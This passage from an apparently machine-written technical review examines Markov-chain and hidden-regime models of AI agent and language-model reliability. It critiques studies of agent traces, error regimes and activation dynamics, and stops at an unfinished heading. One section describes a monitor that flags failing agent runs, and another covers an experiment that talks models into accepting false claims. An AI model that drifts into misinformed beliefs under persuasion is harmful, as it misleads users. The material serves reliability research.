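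Since a mouse earns a reward only by answering correctly, its successes and errors seem to help determine its next state, which a Markov-modulated model doesn't allow. The result also makes discrete states harder to distinguish from a continuous preference, because both depend on the same recent outcomes. Either model might forecast the next error well, but only the discrete-state model implies that the animal's condition changed at a particular moment.

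## Can the visible steps of an AI agent serve as the states?

A mouse's engagement is hidden, but an AI agent's log shows when the agent reads a file, edits code or runs a test. If each activity had its own error rate, an analyst could treat the activities as the states of a Markov chain and would not need to infer a hidden regime. Software engineers have modelled programs this way since 1980.

### Cheung's model of a program

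*A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) describes a program as a set of modules that pass control to one another. Each module's reliability is the probability that it works correctly when it runs. The probabilities of passing control from one module to the next depend on what users ask the program to do, and together they form the user profile. A program with a faulty module can still be reliable for users whose requests rarely reach that module.

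Suppose a coding agent alternates between editing and testing. It edits correctly with probability 0.98 and then always runs a test. It tests correctly with probability 0.95. After a correct test, it returns to editing 60% of the time and submits its work 40% of the time. As in Cheung's model, any mistake ends the run in failure.

This is an *absorbing Markov chain*, which sooner or later enters a state that it can't leave. Success and failure are the absorbing states here, while editing and testing are *transient*. Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, write the probability of moving from module i to module j as R_i × P_ij, the reliability of module i times the probability that it passes control to module j. With editing first, the matrix of moves between the transient states is

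Q = [0, 0.98; 0.57, 0],

and a test leads to success with probability 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38.

The entry of Q^t in row i and column j is the probability that an agent that started in state i is in state j after t moves. Adding these matrices for every t gives the expected number of visits to each state:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1).

This is the matrix version of 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each visit to a state has the same chance of leading straight to success, so

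P(eventual success) = sum over j of N_(start, j) × P(success straight from j).

An agent that starts by editing makes 2.27 edits and runs 2.22 tests on average. Only tests lead straight to success, each with probability 0.38, so the agent succeeds with probability 2.22 × 0.38 = 0.84. *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?* (Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur, 2000) points out that this is equivalent to adding up the probabilities of every path to success, including the infinitely many that go round a loop. Adding up only the paths of ten steps or fewer gives the probability of success within ten steps, which is 0.80.

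The model also shows where an improvement would help most. Raising the reliability of tests to 0.99 would lift the chance of success to 0.93, while perfect edits would lift it only to 0.88. If harder requests made the agent return to editing after 80% of its tests, its chance of success would be 0.73, even if each activity stayed as reliable as before.

Wang and colleagues extended the model to components that run at the same time by treating them as a single state. They applied the extended model to a financial system and got a reliability close to the observed one. An agent that calls several tools at once would need a similar extension.

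All these calculations assume that a module is equally reliable every time it runs, whatever happened earlier. They therefore treat each activity as its own regime.

### Fitting a chain to an agent's log

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) adapted absorbing chains to AI agents. Its method, TraceToChain, estimates a chain from recorded runs and then checks whether it fits. Retrying and reading an error message can also be states, so a wrong step doesn't have to end the run.

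The method describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps into clusters, each of which becomes a state. It does this by *Ward clustering*, which starts with each step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

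The transition probabilities are smoothed counts:

P(i to j) = (moves from i to j + 1) / (visits to i + m + 2),

where m is the number of states and the 2 stands for success and failure. The same formula gives the probabilities of moving to success or failure. Adding 1 to each count prevents a rare event from getting a probability of zero. In a model with five states, if none of 50 visits to a state led straight to failure, the estimated probability of failure from that state is 1/57, or about 0.018.

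TraceToChain then tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. It compares the first-order chain with a second-order chain, which also uses the previous state, and accepts the first-order chain only if it has the lower AIC. With five states, the second-order chain has about 150 parameters instead of 30, so its log-likelihood must be about 120 higher for it to have the lower AIC.

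Another check compares the number of steps in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Tran-Truong and Le advise against using a chain that fails either check. In simulations with 15 sets of runs that had second-order memory, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected none of the chains, while the AIC test rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict how long runs take but misdescribe how one step leads to the next.

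Two methods give intervals for the estimates. One starts from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one, and updates it with the counts. The other, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole runs at random with replacement and refits the chain. The 95% intervals for the probabilities of moving between states had a median width of about 0.1 with either method, but intervals for rare states can be wide relative to the estimate. In the example for ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning with tool use, the estimated probability that a retry led straight to success was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

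Tran-Truong and Le tested the whole method on simulated runs of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, they generated 400 runs from a known chain, added noise to the features, fitted a new chain to half the runs, and compared its predictions with the other half. The largest error in the predicted chance of success by any given step was 0.053 across the seven frameworks. In a sample of 200 runs, a proportion near one half has a standard error of 0.035, so sampling noise could explain much of this error.

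These held-out runs were controlled and synthetic, so the test shows that TraceToChain can recover an absorbing chain when one produced the data, but not whether real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le postponed work on raw runs from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, and τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. Those runs first need consistent features for every step.

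The chain also gives the chance that several runs all succeed. If k runs are independent and each succeeds with probability R, this is R^k. Tran-Truong and Le prove that a hidden condition shared by the runs can only raise it, because

average of p^k ≥ (average of p)^k,

where p is the probability of success under each condition. Suppose an agent succeeds 98% of the time with one prompt template and 70% with another, and each batch of five runs uses one of them at random. The average is 84%, so the independent formula gives a 0.42 chance that all five succeed, but the true chance is 0.54. An analyst who finds a gap like this knows that the runs share something, although a difficult task could have the same effect as a poor template.

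### How much earlier steps matter in real runs

Studies of recorded runs have measured how well the current activity predicts the next one, with uncertainty expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) sorted 87,140 steps from 10,515 runs into 29 behaviours. In these runs, four older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had to judge whether warnings from a code scanner pointed to real vulnerabilities. Knowing the current behaviour cut the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is equivalent to going from about 18 equally likely options to about 10. Also knowing the previous behaviour removed at most another 0.02 bits, so a first-order chain, which predicts the next behaviour from the current one alone, loses very little on these runs.

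In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found that, in other data, activities before the last one also helped predict the next. They built a model for each of twelve public datasets, most of them records of AI agents at work. Each state is the last activity, with one extra state for the start, so the models have between 7 and 43 states. Across five datasets, knowing the state cut the average uncertainty about the next activity from 2.44 to 0.93 bits. Using up to seven earlier activities reduced it further, from 1.07 to 0.69 bits on coding runs by SWE-agent and from 0.64 to 0.46 bits on SWE-smith, another coding dataset.

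This longer memory could come from coarse labels rather than a hidden regime. In SWE-smith, an edit and a command both lead to a step labelled "tool", so that label doesn't show whether the tool is responding to an edit or a command. More specific labels might recover some of this information. In conversations, *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that the previous turn has the most influence on whether a behaviour recurs, and that the influence drops sharply for earlier turns.

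Even if an agent's next activity depends only on its current one, its error rate might depend on a persistent regime that the labels don't record. The chain could then pass both of TraceToChain's checks without capturing that regime.

Even labels that record errors may not reveal the regime. After a correct step, the two-regime agent's chance of an error on the next step is 0.040 if the step before the correct one was an error and 0.011 if it wasn't. This is second-order memory, but an error followed by a correct step makes up only about 1% of consecutive pairs of steps, so the AIC test would need several thousand steps to detect it, even with just two labels, "error" and "correct".

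### Predicting failure from part of a run

Cho and colleagues also used their states to predict which runs would fail, based on how often the agent visited each state, how many errors occurred there, and how improbable its moves were under the model. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On real runs, AUROC ranged from 0.77 for desktop tasks to 0.94 for customer service at a telecom company.

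On SWE-agent, features from the first half of a run gave an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.784 for the full run. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the first half gave 78% of the full run's improvement over guessing. The simple ratio of the two scores, 92%, overstates the first half's predictive value because it includes that 0.5 baseline.

A simple monitor for SWE-agent flagged runs that kept cycling through a few states, on average 32% of the way through the run. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so a flag barely changed the odds of failure. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 for flagging every run. The underlying features do contain some early information about failure, with an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through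 the run.

For customer service tasks, the same states and moves between them fitted the runs of four language models. Successful and failed runs also had the same states and moves, and differed only in how often each move occurred. The set of visible activities therefore seems to depend mostly on the tools and the task, and only the frequencies of the moves could show whether an agent is doing well.

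### The same activity, done well or badly

The activity label "running a test" may cover both a step where the agent runs the right test and reads the result correctly and a step where it runs the wrong test and misreads the result. In SWE-smith, the error rate in the editing state was 0.31 in failed runs and 0.12 in successful ones, so a model with one error rate for editing would be wrong for both groups.

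This comparison is only weak evidence for a hidden regime, because errors partly determine which runs fail. Suppose every edit has the same 17% chance of being wrong, each run has six edits, and a run fails if two or more are wrong. About 27% of runs would fail. The error rate would be 38% in the failed runs and 9% in the successful ones, a larger gap than in SWE-smith, even though every run started with the same chance of failing. A fairer comparison would group runs by what happened before an edit, rather than by how they ended.

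Dar's data provide better evidence that models can behave similarly and still reach verdicts of different quality. When two models worked on the same warning, the similarity of their behaviour averaged 0.58 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of behaviours. Pairs that reached opposite verdicts were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek R1 read the same three files in the same order, and one called the code vulnerable while the other didn't. Dar concludes that "disagreement and error live in the judgment, not in the investigation". At least for this task, knowing which files each model read would be little help in telling which verdict was right.

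Other labels for the same steps were much more informative. When Dar grouped verdicts by the subject of the code, accuracy ranged from 0.24 for certain problems in web pages to 0.88 for third-party or non-production code. An analyst can therefore improve a visible-state model by labelling what a step is about as well as its type.

All four models misjudged the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each had erred independently at its own rate. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project in which the benchmark's answers may be wrong. Without that project, the count was still 309, with about 65 expected. Something about the warnings, such as their difficulty, must have affected all four models, and it isn't visible in the models' activities.

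### States learned from what happens next

Steps with the same label can also lead to different next steps, depending on what came before. For example, an edit after a failed test may be followed by different steps than an edit at the start of a run. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns such distinctions from data. A language model first assigns each action and its result to a category. The Alergia algorithm then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges branches if the steps that follow them look statistically similar. Steps with the same label remain separate states if what follows them differs.

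Learned states let the model keep relevant history without a hidden variable. The record of labels determines the current state exactly, whereas a hidden Markov model gives only a probability for each regime. For the two-regime agent, a learned state might mean "within ten steps of an error", which is a rough substitute for "probably degraded".

The drawback of having more states is that each one has fewer observations. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept, with 20 runs of at most 20 steps on each of 12 test machines. One of their models had 57 states, so it had at most about seven steps of data per state on average. Cho and colleagues tried Alergia on their larger datasets, and it produced up to six times as many states as their own method. But its states predicted failure less well than theirs on eight of the nine datasets with usable outcomes, which they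 attribute to having fewer observations per state.

Cho and colleagues also fitted hidden Markov models, with as many hidden states as their own models had. They checked only whether the hidden Markov models could reproduce the sequence of activities, so the comparison doesn't show whether an activity has more than one error rate.

### When a hidden layer is needed

Activity labels help predict errors if some activities go wrong more often than others. They are sufficient as states only if, once the current activity is known, the earlier record doesn't change the chance of an error. Suppose the two-regime agent spends half its steps reading and half editing in each regime.

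| Regime | Error rate when reading | Error rate when editing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Degraded | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Long-run average | 0.0058 | 0.0174 |

The labels are useful, because edits go wrong three times as often as reads. But each activity goes wrong 25 times as often in the degraded regime, and the labels don't show the regime. A model like Cheung's would forecast an error probability of 0.017 for every edit, when the true probability is 0.063 right after an error and about 0.011 after a long stretch without one.

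A hidden layer can use both the agent's activities and its errors. Each regime would have its own probability for each activity and its own error rate within that activity. Frequent retries could then be evidence of the degraded regime, as repeated commands were in the earlier example. But if the agent's mix of activities were the same in both regimes, as in the table, only the errors would distinguish them, and a log without error labels could not be used to identify the regime.

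Such error labels can be quick to produce. Dar used a small decision model to find local mistakes in a sample of 11,760 steps in under five minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needlessly repeated a call at least 2.6 times per 1,000 steps, and the other three models did so at least 10.5 times. These are lower bounds because Dar sorted only the most suspicious 5% of steps into types of mistake.

If each step is labeled with its activity and whether it contains an error, an analyst can compare the error rate for the same activity when there has been an earlier error and when there has not. If the rates are equal, the visible activities may be enough to serve as the states. If they differ, the agent may have a hidden regime, but a hard task or damage from the earlier error could also explain the difference.

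## What do hidden-regime models fitted to language models show?

Researchers have looked for hidden regimes in records of language models' right and wrong answers and in the models' *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A hidden Markov model fitted to the answers gives each regime an error rate, but for regimes found in activations, researchers must separately check whether the language model makes more errors in some than in others.

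### Right and wrong answers in one long conversation

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted a hidden Markov model to the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The tasks came from two domains, each with two benchmarks as its subdomains:

- Reasoning: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE-H (multiple-choice reading comprehension)
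- Coding: DS-1000 (data science tasks) and MBPP (Python programming problems)

Each language model worked through a domain's tasks in one conversation, with all the earlier questions and answers still in its context. It started a new conversation for the other domain. BoolQ came before RACE-H, and DS-1000 came before MBPP.

Each domain has its own hidden Markov chain, and every combination of state and subdomain has its own success probability. A bad state could therefore lower accuracy on RACE-H more than on BoolQ. Within a domain, all these probabilities come from one beta distribution, whose mean and spread the model also estimates. This *partial pooling* pulls estimates based on only a few tasks towards the domain's average.

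To forecast several tasks in a row, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues first average the success probabilities in each state, using the operational profile as weights. If θ_s is this average for state s, and A_(s,s') is the probability of moving from state s to state s' before the next task, the chance of n successes in a row is

R_s(1) = θ_s

R_s(n) = θ_s × sum over s' of A_(s,s') × R_s'(n − 1).

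To succeed n times in a row, the language model has to succeed at the current task, move to some state s', and then succeed n − 1 more times. This is the same calculation as for the two-regime agent's chance of a clean run, written one step at a time. Overall reliability is a weighted average of the two domains' results, so it doesn't cover a conversation that mixes reasoning with coding.

The fitted model for Claude on reasoning has three states. The last two columns of the table follow from the published success and switching probabilities.

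| State | Success probability | Chance of staying for the next task | Average spell | Chance of 20 successes in a row, starting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 45 tasks | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 16 tasks | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 21 tasks | 0.016 |

These apparently strong, lasting regimes don't fit well with the study's other results. In the long run, a language model that followed the published switching probabilities would spend 50% of its tasks in state 1, 23% in state 2 and 28% in state 3, and would get 69% of them right. Yet Claude's estimated chance of success on the next task was 0.893. It was 0.889 after Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled the results into a random order, so that the estimate depended on little besides the overall share of right answers. Claude therefore probably got close to 89% right. One possible explanation is that the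 conversation contained few spells in the two poor states, which would make the estimated probabilities of entering and leaving them very uncertain.

### One state or three

To choose the number of states, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues fitted each model to the first 70% of a conversation and scored it by the log probability it gave to the remaining answers. Higher scores, which are closer to zero, are better.

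| Language model and domain | Score with one state | Score with three states | States chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.215 | 3 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.047 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.379 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.363 | 3 |

Summed over all four conversations, the three-state model scored 1.2 lower than the one-state model. For Claude on reasoning, the three-state model scored 0.212 higher, which means the held-out answers were only 1.24 times as probable under it as under the one-state model. For GPT-5.2 on coding, they were 1.31 times as probable. For Claude on coding, the answers were 4.5 times as probable under the one-state model. By comparison, an example mouse's 900 held-out choices were about 10^24 times as probable under a three-state model as under the standard lapse model.

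The third state also added very little. With two states, the score for Claude on reasoning was already −72.228. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues preferred three states to four because the fourth added too little to justify the extra computation, but by the same reasoning two would be preferable to three. They do say that three shouldn't be taken as the true number of states.

The study also reports a much larger difference on simulated outcomes, which were generated by a hidden Markov model with a 0.90 chance of staying in the same state. On the held-out part, a hidden Markov model scored −716.73 and a model with independent outcomes scored −737.65, which means the hidden Markov model made those outcomes about a billion times as probable. The method can therefore detect strong regimes in a long record. The scores for Claude's reasoning conversation are about a tenth as large, so a gain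 of the same proportion would have been roughly 2, but the actual gain was roughly 0.2.

### Wider intervals

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues emphasize uncertainty more. For Claude on reasoning, their 95% interval for success on the next task was 0.218 wide, much wider than the independent model's. They conclude that ignoring dependence between tasks may lead to overconfident reliability estimates.

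That can happen, as it did with the binomial interval for the two-regime agent. But a three-state model also has many more unknowns than a one-state model, so its interval could be wide even if the tasks were independent.

The shuffled results suggest that this is what happened. Shuffling the answers removes any tendency for failures to cluster, so an interval that was wide because of clustering should narrow. Instead, the interval's width increased slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. When Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled whole blocks of tasks, which preserves the order within each block, the width was 0.205.

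The simulations point the same way.

| Simulated outcomes | Interval width, hidden Markov model | Interval width, independent model | Estimation error, hidden Markov model | Estimation error, independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 0.162 | 0.024 | 0.0006 | 0.0075 |
| Independent | 0.146 | 0.026 | 0.0217 | 0.0080 |

The hidden Markov model's interval was about six times as wide as the independent model's whether the outcomes were dependent or independent, so its width is almost no help in telling the two cases apart. When the outcomes were independent, the extra states also made the estimate less accurate. When they were dependent, the independent model's error was still less than half the width of its interval, so that interval probably contained the true value. One simulated record isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, but this one isn't an example of overconfidence.

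### What four conversations can show

The study has only one conversation for each language model and domain, so it can't show whether a pattern is a property of the model or an accident of that session. If Claude went through a bad spell after 300 questions, a second conversation could show whether bad spells of similar length and severity happen again.

A cluster of failures could also come from the order of the questions. In an excerpt from the coding conversation, the second task is to count connected regions in an image and the third is to find their centres of mass. A language model that misunderstands connected regions could fail both. GCC failed tests in clusters for a similar reason, because developers had put similar tests side by side. Shuffling the results afterwards can't rule this out, because the language model never answered the questions in the new order.

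The split between fitting and testing is another limitation. RACE-H came after BoolQ and has about the same weight, so the last 30% of the reasoning conversation probably contained only RACE-H questions. The held-out part was also short. At an accuracy of 89%, each answer lowers the score by about 0.35 on average, so a score of −72 suggests around 200 questions. The same calculation gives only about 35 tasks for Claude on coding. A sample of that size might not include a degraded spell that happens once in 100 tasks.

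Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn against treating it as direct evidence that a growing context affects reliability. Their conversations also differ from agent trajectories because each task is a single prompt with its own correct answer. A wrong answer doesn't damage the material for the next task, as an agent's mistake would if it deleted a file the agent needed later.

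Error rates and switching probabilities estimated on earlier language models may not apply to the stronger ones released since. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) asked eight coding agents to prove that 159 programs meet their specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0% of the programs, compared with 3.8% for the older Opus 4.5.

### Regimes in activations

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the activations of eight language models at the end of each sentence as the models reasoned through benchmark questions. Each recording was a list of thousands of numbers, too long to model directly, so they reduced it to 40 weighted combinations of those numbers, which kept about half of the variation.

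They then fitted a *switching linear dynamical system*, in which each regime has its own linear formula for the change from one sentence to the next:

change in activations = M_s × current activations + b_s + noise.

The matrix M_s and the vector b_s depend on the regime s, and a Markov chain governs the transitions between regimes. This is like Hamilton's regime-switching regression, with activations in place of economic growth. A regime is therefore a pattern in how activations change, regardless of the language model's accuracy.

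Information criteria pointed to four regimes, which Carson and Reisizadeh suggest could be phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together or getting stuck in a failing loop. With four regimes, the model predicted 68% of the variation (R²) in the next sentence's activations, compared with 51% for a single linear formula. This comparison isn't quite like for like, because the single formula used the full list of activations. In a separate test where both used the same 40 combinations, the figures were 74% and 58%, so the advantage of four regimes was about the same.

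Better prediction doesn't prove that a language model switches between distinct conditions, because several linear formulas can also approximate a single curved relationship. The roughly 9,800 trajectories also average only about four moves from one sentence to the next (about 40,000 in total), which is very little for estimating how long a regime lasts.

The prediction may also have used later sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities using only the sentences so far, but they report calculating them with forward-backward inference, which normally uses later sentences too. If it did so here, the model had some information about the activations it was supposed to predict, and 68% is too high for a forecast based only on the sentences so far.

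The regimes transferred better between tasks than between language models. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on school maths problems predicted 73% of the variation on those problems and 65% on questions from another benchmark. For Mistral-7B on the same maths problems, it predicted only 48%. All eight language models are old, so an analyst would have to refit the system before applying it to a current model.

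### Regimes defined by false beliefs

Carson and Reisizadeh came closer to measuring errors in a separate experiment, in which they tried to talk Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B into false claims about topics such as public health. They collected about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 sentences each. At each step, they asked the language model whether the claim was true and calculated a belief score:

belief score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

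Most trajectories either stayed near 0 or jumped towards 1, so Carson and Reisizadeh used three regimes: factual (a score below 0.2), uncertain, and misinformed (above 0.8). Misleading prompts made a switch to the misinformed regime much more likely. The switching probabilities therefore depend on a covariate, namely whether the latest prompt was misleading.

The model correctly predicted whether the language model would end up accepting the claim in 88% of Llama's trajectories and 85% of Gemma's. The paper's text and table give different accuracies for the simpler methods, but none is above 78%.

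Here the regimes do relate to errors, but partly by definition, because the misinformed regime is defined by a high score for belief in a false claim. To show that the language model is less reliable in general while in that regime, someone would have to test whether it also makes more errors on unrelated questions.

### Language models trained to reason

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted a similar model to pairs of language models, one a base model and the other further trained in step-by-step reasoning. The regimes again represent different rules for how activations change from sentence to sentence. Before fitting the model, the researchers compressed the activations with a neural network trained to place neighbouring sentences close together.

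In the table, persistence is the share of sentences in the same state as the previous sentence. The effective number of states is a count that gives less weight to rarely used states.

| Pair | Effective states, base | Effective states, reasoning | Persistence, base | Persistence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
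| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Persistence doesn't rise in every pair, despite the paper's title. For Llama, the average spell grows from about 3.3 to 5.6 sentences, but for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, persistence falls very slightly. For the smallest Qwen pair, it rises on two benchmarks and falls on the other two.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the number of states also changes. Harrasse and colleagues prove that adding unnecessary states can lower persistence without changing the fit. If an analyst split the two-regime agent's normal regime into two identical copies and chose between them at random at each normal step, the predicted errors would stay the same, but persistence would drop from 0.98 to 0.59.

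When Harrasse and colleagues used five states for every language model, persistence was higher after reasoning training in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four benchmarks. In another test, they kept five states and used only maths problems that both models in a pair had solved. Persistence for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the average spell lengthened from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences. So whether this pair shows a rise depends on how the analyst sets the number of states.

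Harrasse and colleagues regard another measure as their most consistent evidence, because it rose in all four pairs. For each state, it measures how far the probabilities of the next state are from being equal. But if staying put is the only move with more than an equal share of the probability, this distance is simply

chance of staying − 1 / number of states.

This formula reproduces all eight published averages to within 0.02 from the persistence and effective number of states in the table. The measure therefore adds almost no information beyond those two, and it can rise just because a language model uses more states.

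### Shuffled sentences and swapped states

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the regimes reflect the order of reasoning by shuffling the sentences within each trajectory and refitting the model. On school maths problems, the average spell in one regime fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning training. The switching model predicted activations better than a single linear formula when the sentences were in order, but it did worse once they were shuffled. The regimes therefore depend on sentence order and are more than clusters of similar sentences.

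But this doesn't show that the changes are sudden. Most solutions begin by setting up the problem and end with an answer. If activations changed gradually between the two, shuffling would also destroy that pattern, and a model with a few regimes could divide the gradual change into stages.

In the same test on the original, unshuffled order, switching improved prediction less for the reasoning-trained model than for the base model in all six published comparisons on two maths benchmarks. For Llama on the school problems, it raised R² by 0.039 after reasoning training and 0.088 before it. If reasoning training created distinct regimes, one would expect switching to help more afterwards.

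In a state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted formulas but randomly exchanged which state used which formula. Predictions became much worse in every case, so the formulas differ and the states aren't interchangeable. But some loss was almost inevitable, because the fitting procedure had chosen each formula to suit the sentences assigned to its state. The swap also changes only the statistical model, so it can't show that the regimes affect the language model's answers.

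In a further experiment, Harrasse and colleagues did change the language model, by nudging a base model's activations every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) towards the changes typical of its reasoning-trained counterpart. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight original attempts. Over eight new attempts, the smallest Qwen model solved 60% of the school maths problems at least once, and Llama solved 46%.

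The comparison figure of 0% is misleading because the problems were selected for having eight failed attempts. A language model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and would solve it at least once in another eight attempts 57% of the time. A fair comparison needs eight new attempts without the nudges.

### Stopping weak solutions early

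Harrasse and colleagues also tried using the states to improve answers. They gave each state a value based on whether solutions that passed through it reached a correct answer. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four solutions, pauses them after a quarter of the allowed length, and continues only the most promising one. It then generates more solutions and picks a final answer by a fixed scoring rule. They compared this with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several solutions.

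PrefixGuard did better in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and benchmark, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. If it made no difference and the 12 results were independent, it would do better in 11 or more about 0.3% of the time. The individual gains are less certain because each test used only 18 to 50 difficult problems. The largest gain, 12.5 points, was two or three extra correct answers on 21 problems.

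The improvement doesn't show how much the regimes contributed, because PrefixGuard's score for an unfinished solution combines a general measure of reasoning quality with three terms based on the regimes: the value of the moves between them, how typical those moves are, and a penalty for time in regimes linked to failure. Comparing the full score with the reasoning-quality measure alone would show how much the regimes add.

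### From activations to error rates

Neither activation study reports an error rate for each regime. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their four regimes to the reasoning process and did not try to predict whether the final answers were right. Harrasse and colleagues come closer with the values in PrefixGuard, but they don't publish how often solutions fail after passing through each state. Without those figures, an analyst can't use these regimes, which describe patterns of computation, in place of the normal and degraded regimes.

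Some of the states seem to represent stages of work. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its purpose. In the smallest Qwen model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Even if solutions often failed after entering this state, the state might not be a degraded condition, because a language model may check its work more when a problem is hard or when it has already made a mistake.

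To measure error rates by regime, researchers could label each sentence as correct or wrong, fit the regimes without those labels, and then compare the share of wrong sentences in each. They should also check that the regimes predict errors better than simpler signals do, because activations may add little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first predicted errors from information available in the output, then added activations. This raised AUROC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. The study used activations directly, without dividing them into regimes, but a regime is a summary of the same activations and can't contain more information than they do.

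Activations can predict errors partly because they reflect how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested activations from early in the reasoning, before the language model had committed to an answer. When the prediction already accounted for difficulty, activations did little to improve comparisons between answers to different questions. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. The second result is more promising for a regime model, because a regime is supposed to explain why the same language model succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on another.

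## Can the data tell regimes from task difficulty or from the effects of earlier errors?

Bursts of errors and a hazard that changes during a run are signs of regimes, but they have two other common explanations. First, some tasks are harder than others, so an agent may face a higher risk at every step of a hard task without changing its condition. Statisticians model this difference as a *frailty*, a fixed, unobserved multiplier on the hazard. Second, an error can raise the chance of later errors, an effect called *state dependence*. For example, an agent that deletes a file it needs may then fail at every step that uses the file.

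The explanations call for different remedies. Restarting the agent might end a degraded regime, but it can't make a hard task easier or restore a deleted file.

### When the hard tasks drop out

Suppose an agent never changes regime but works on easy and hard tasks. Its error probability at every step is 0.0073 on easy tasks, which make up 94.94% of the total, and 0.0927 on hard tasks, which make up the other 5.06%. Of 10,000 runs, 9,494 are on easy tasks and 506 on hard ones. At the first step, 69 easy runs and 47 hard runs have an error, so the hazard is 0.0116. After 50 steps, about 6,590 easy runs but only four hard runs are still error-free, and the hazard has fallen to 0.0073. It fell because nearly all the hard runs had already had an error and left the error-free group, while the error probability on each task stayed the same.

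These numbers come from the earlier formula for the two-regime agent's chance of n steps without an error, 0.9494 × 0.99272^n + 0.0506 × 0.90730^n. The same formula describes the agent with two kinds of task, because error rates of 0.0073 and 0.0927 per step leave chances of 0.9927 and 0.9073 of avoiding an error at each step. The two agents therefore have exactly the same distribution of first-error times, so we couldn't tell which one switches regime from any amount of data on first errors.

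The formula has three free numbers: the two decay rates and one weight, since the weights add up to one. The two-regime model has four parameters, even if runs start in the long-run mix of regimes. Three numbers can't determine four parameters, so many agents with different parameters fit the same first-error times. The table gives three of them.

| Agent | Error probability, normal regime or easy task | Error probability, degraded regime or hard task | Normal to degraded | Degraded to normal | Chance of an error 50 steps after an error |
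|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in the normal regime | 0 | 0.0437 | 0.0155 | 0.0427 | 0.013 |
| Two-regime example | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| Fixed task difficulty | 0.0073 | 0.0927 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

The last column can be computed only if runs continue past their first error. On the step right after an error, all three agents have a 0.042 chance of another one. Fifty steps later, most degraded spells have ended but hard tasks remain hard, which separates the task-difficulty agent from the two switching agents. The switching agents are still difficult to tell apart, at 0.013 and 0.014, so estimating all four parameters would require many long runs that continue past the first error.

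First-error times contain no information about state dependence, because it begins only after the first error. An agent with a hazard of 0.0116 before its first error and 0.042 afterwards would have a flat first-error hazard. In real data, tasks would probably also differ in difficulty, which would make the first-error hazard fall.

### The dispute over time horizons

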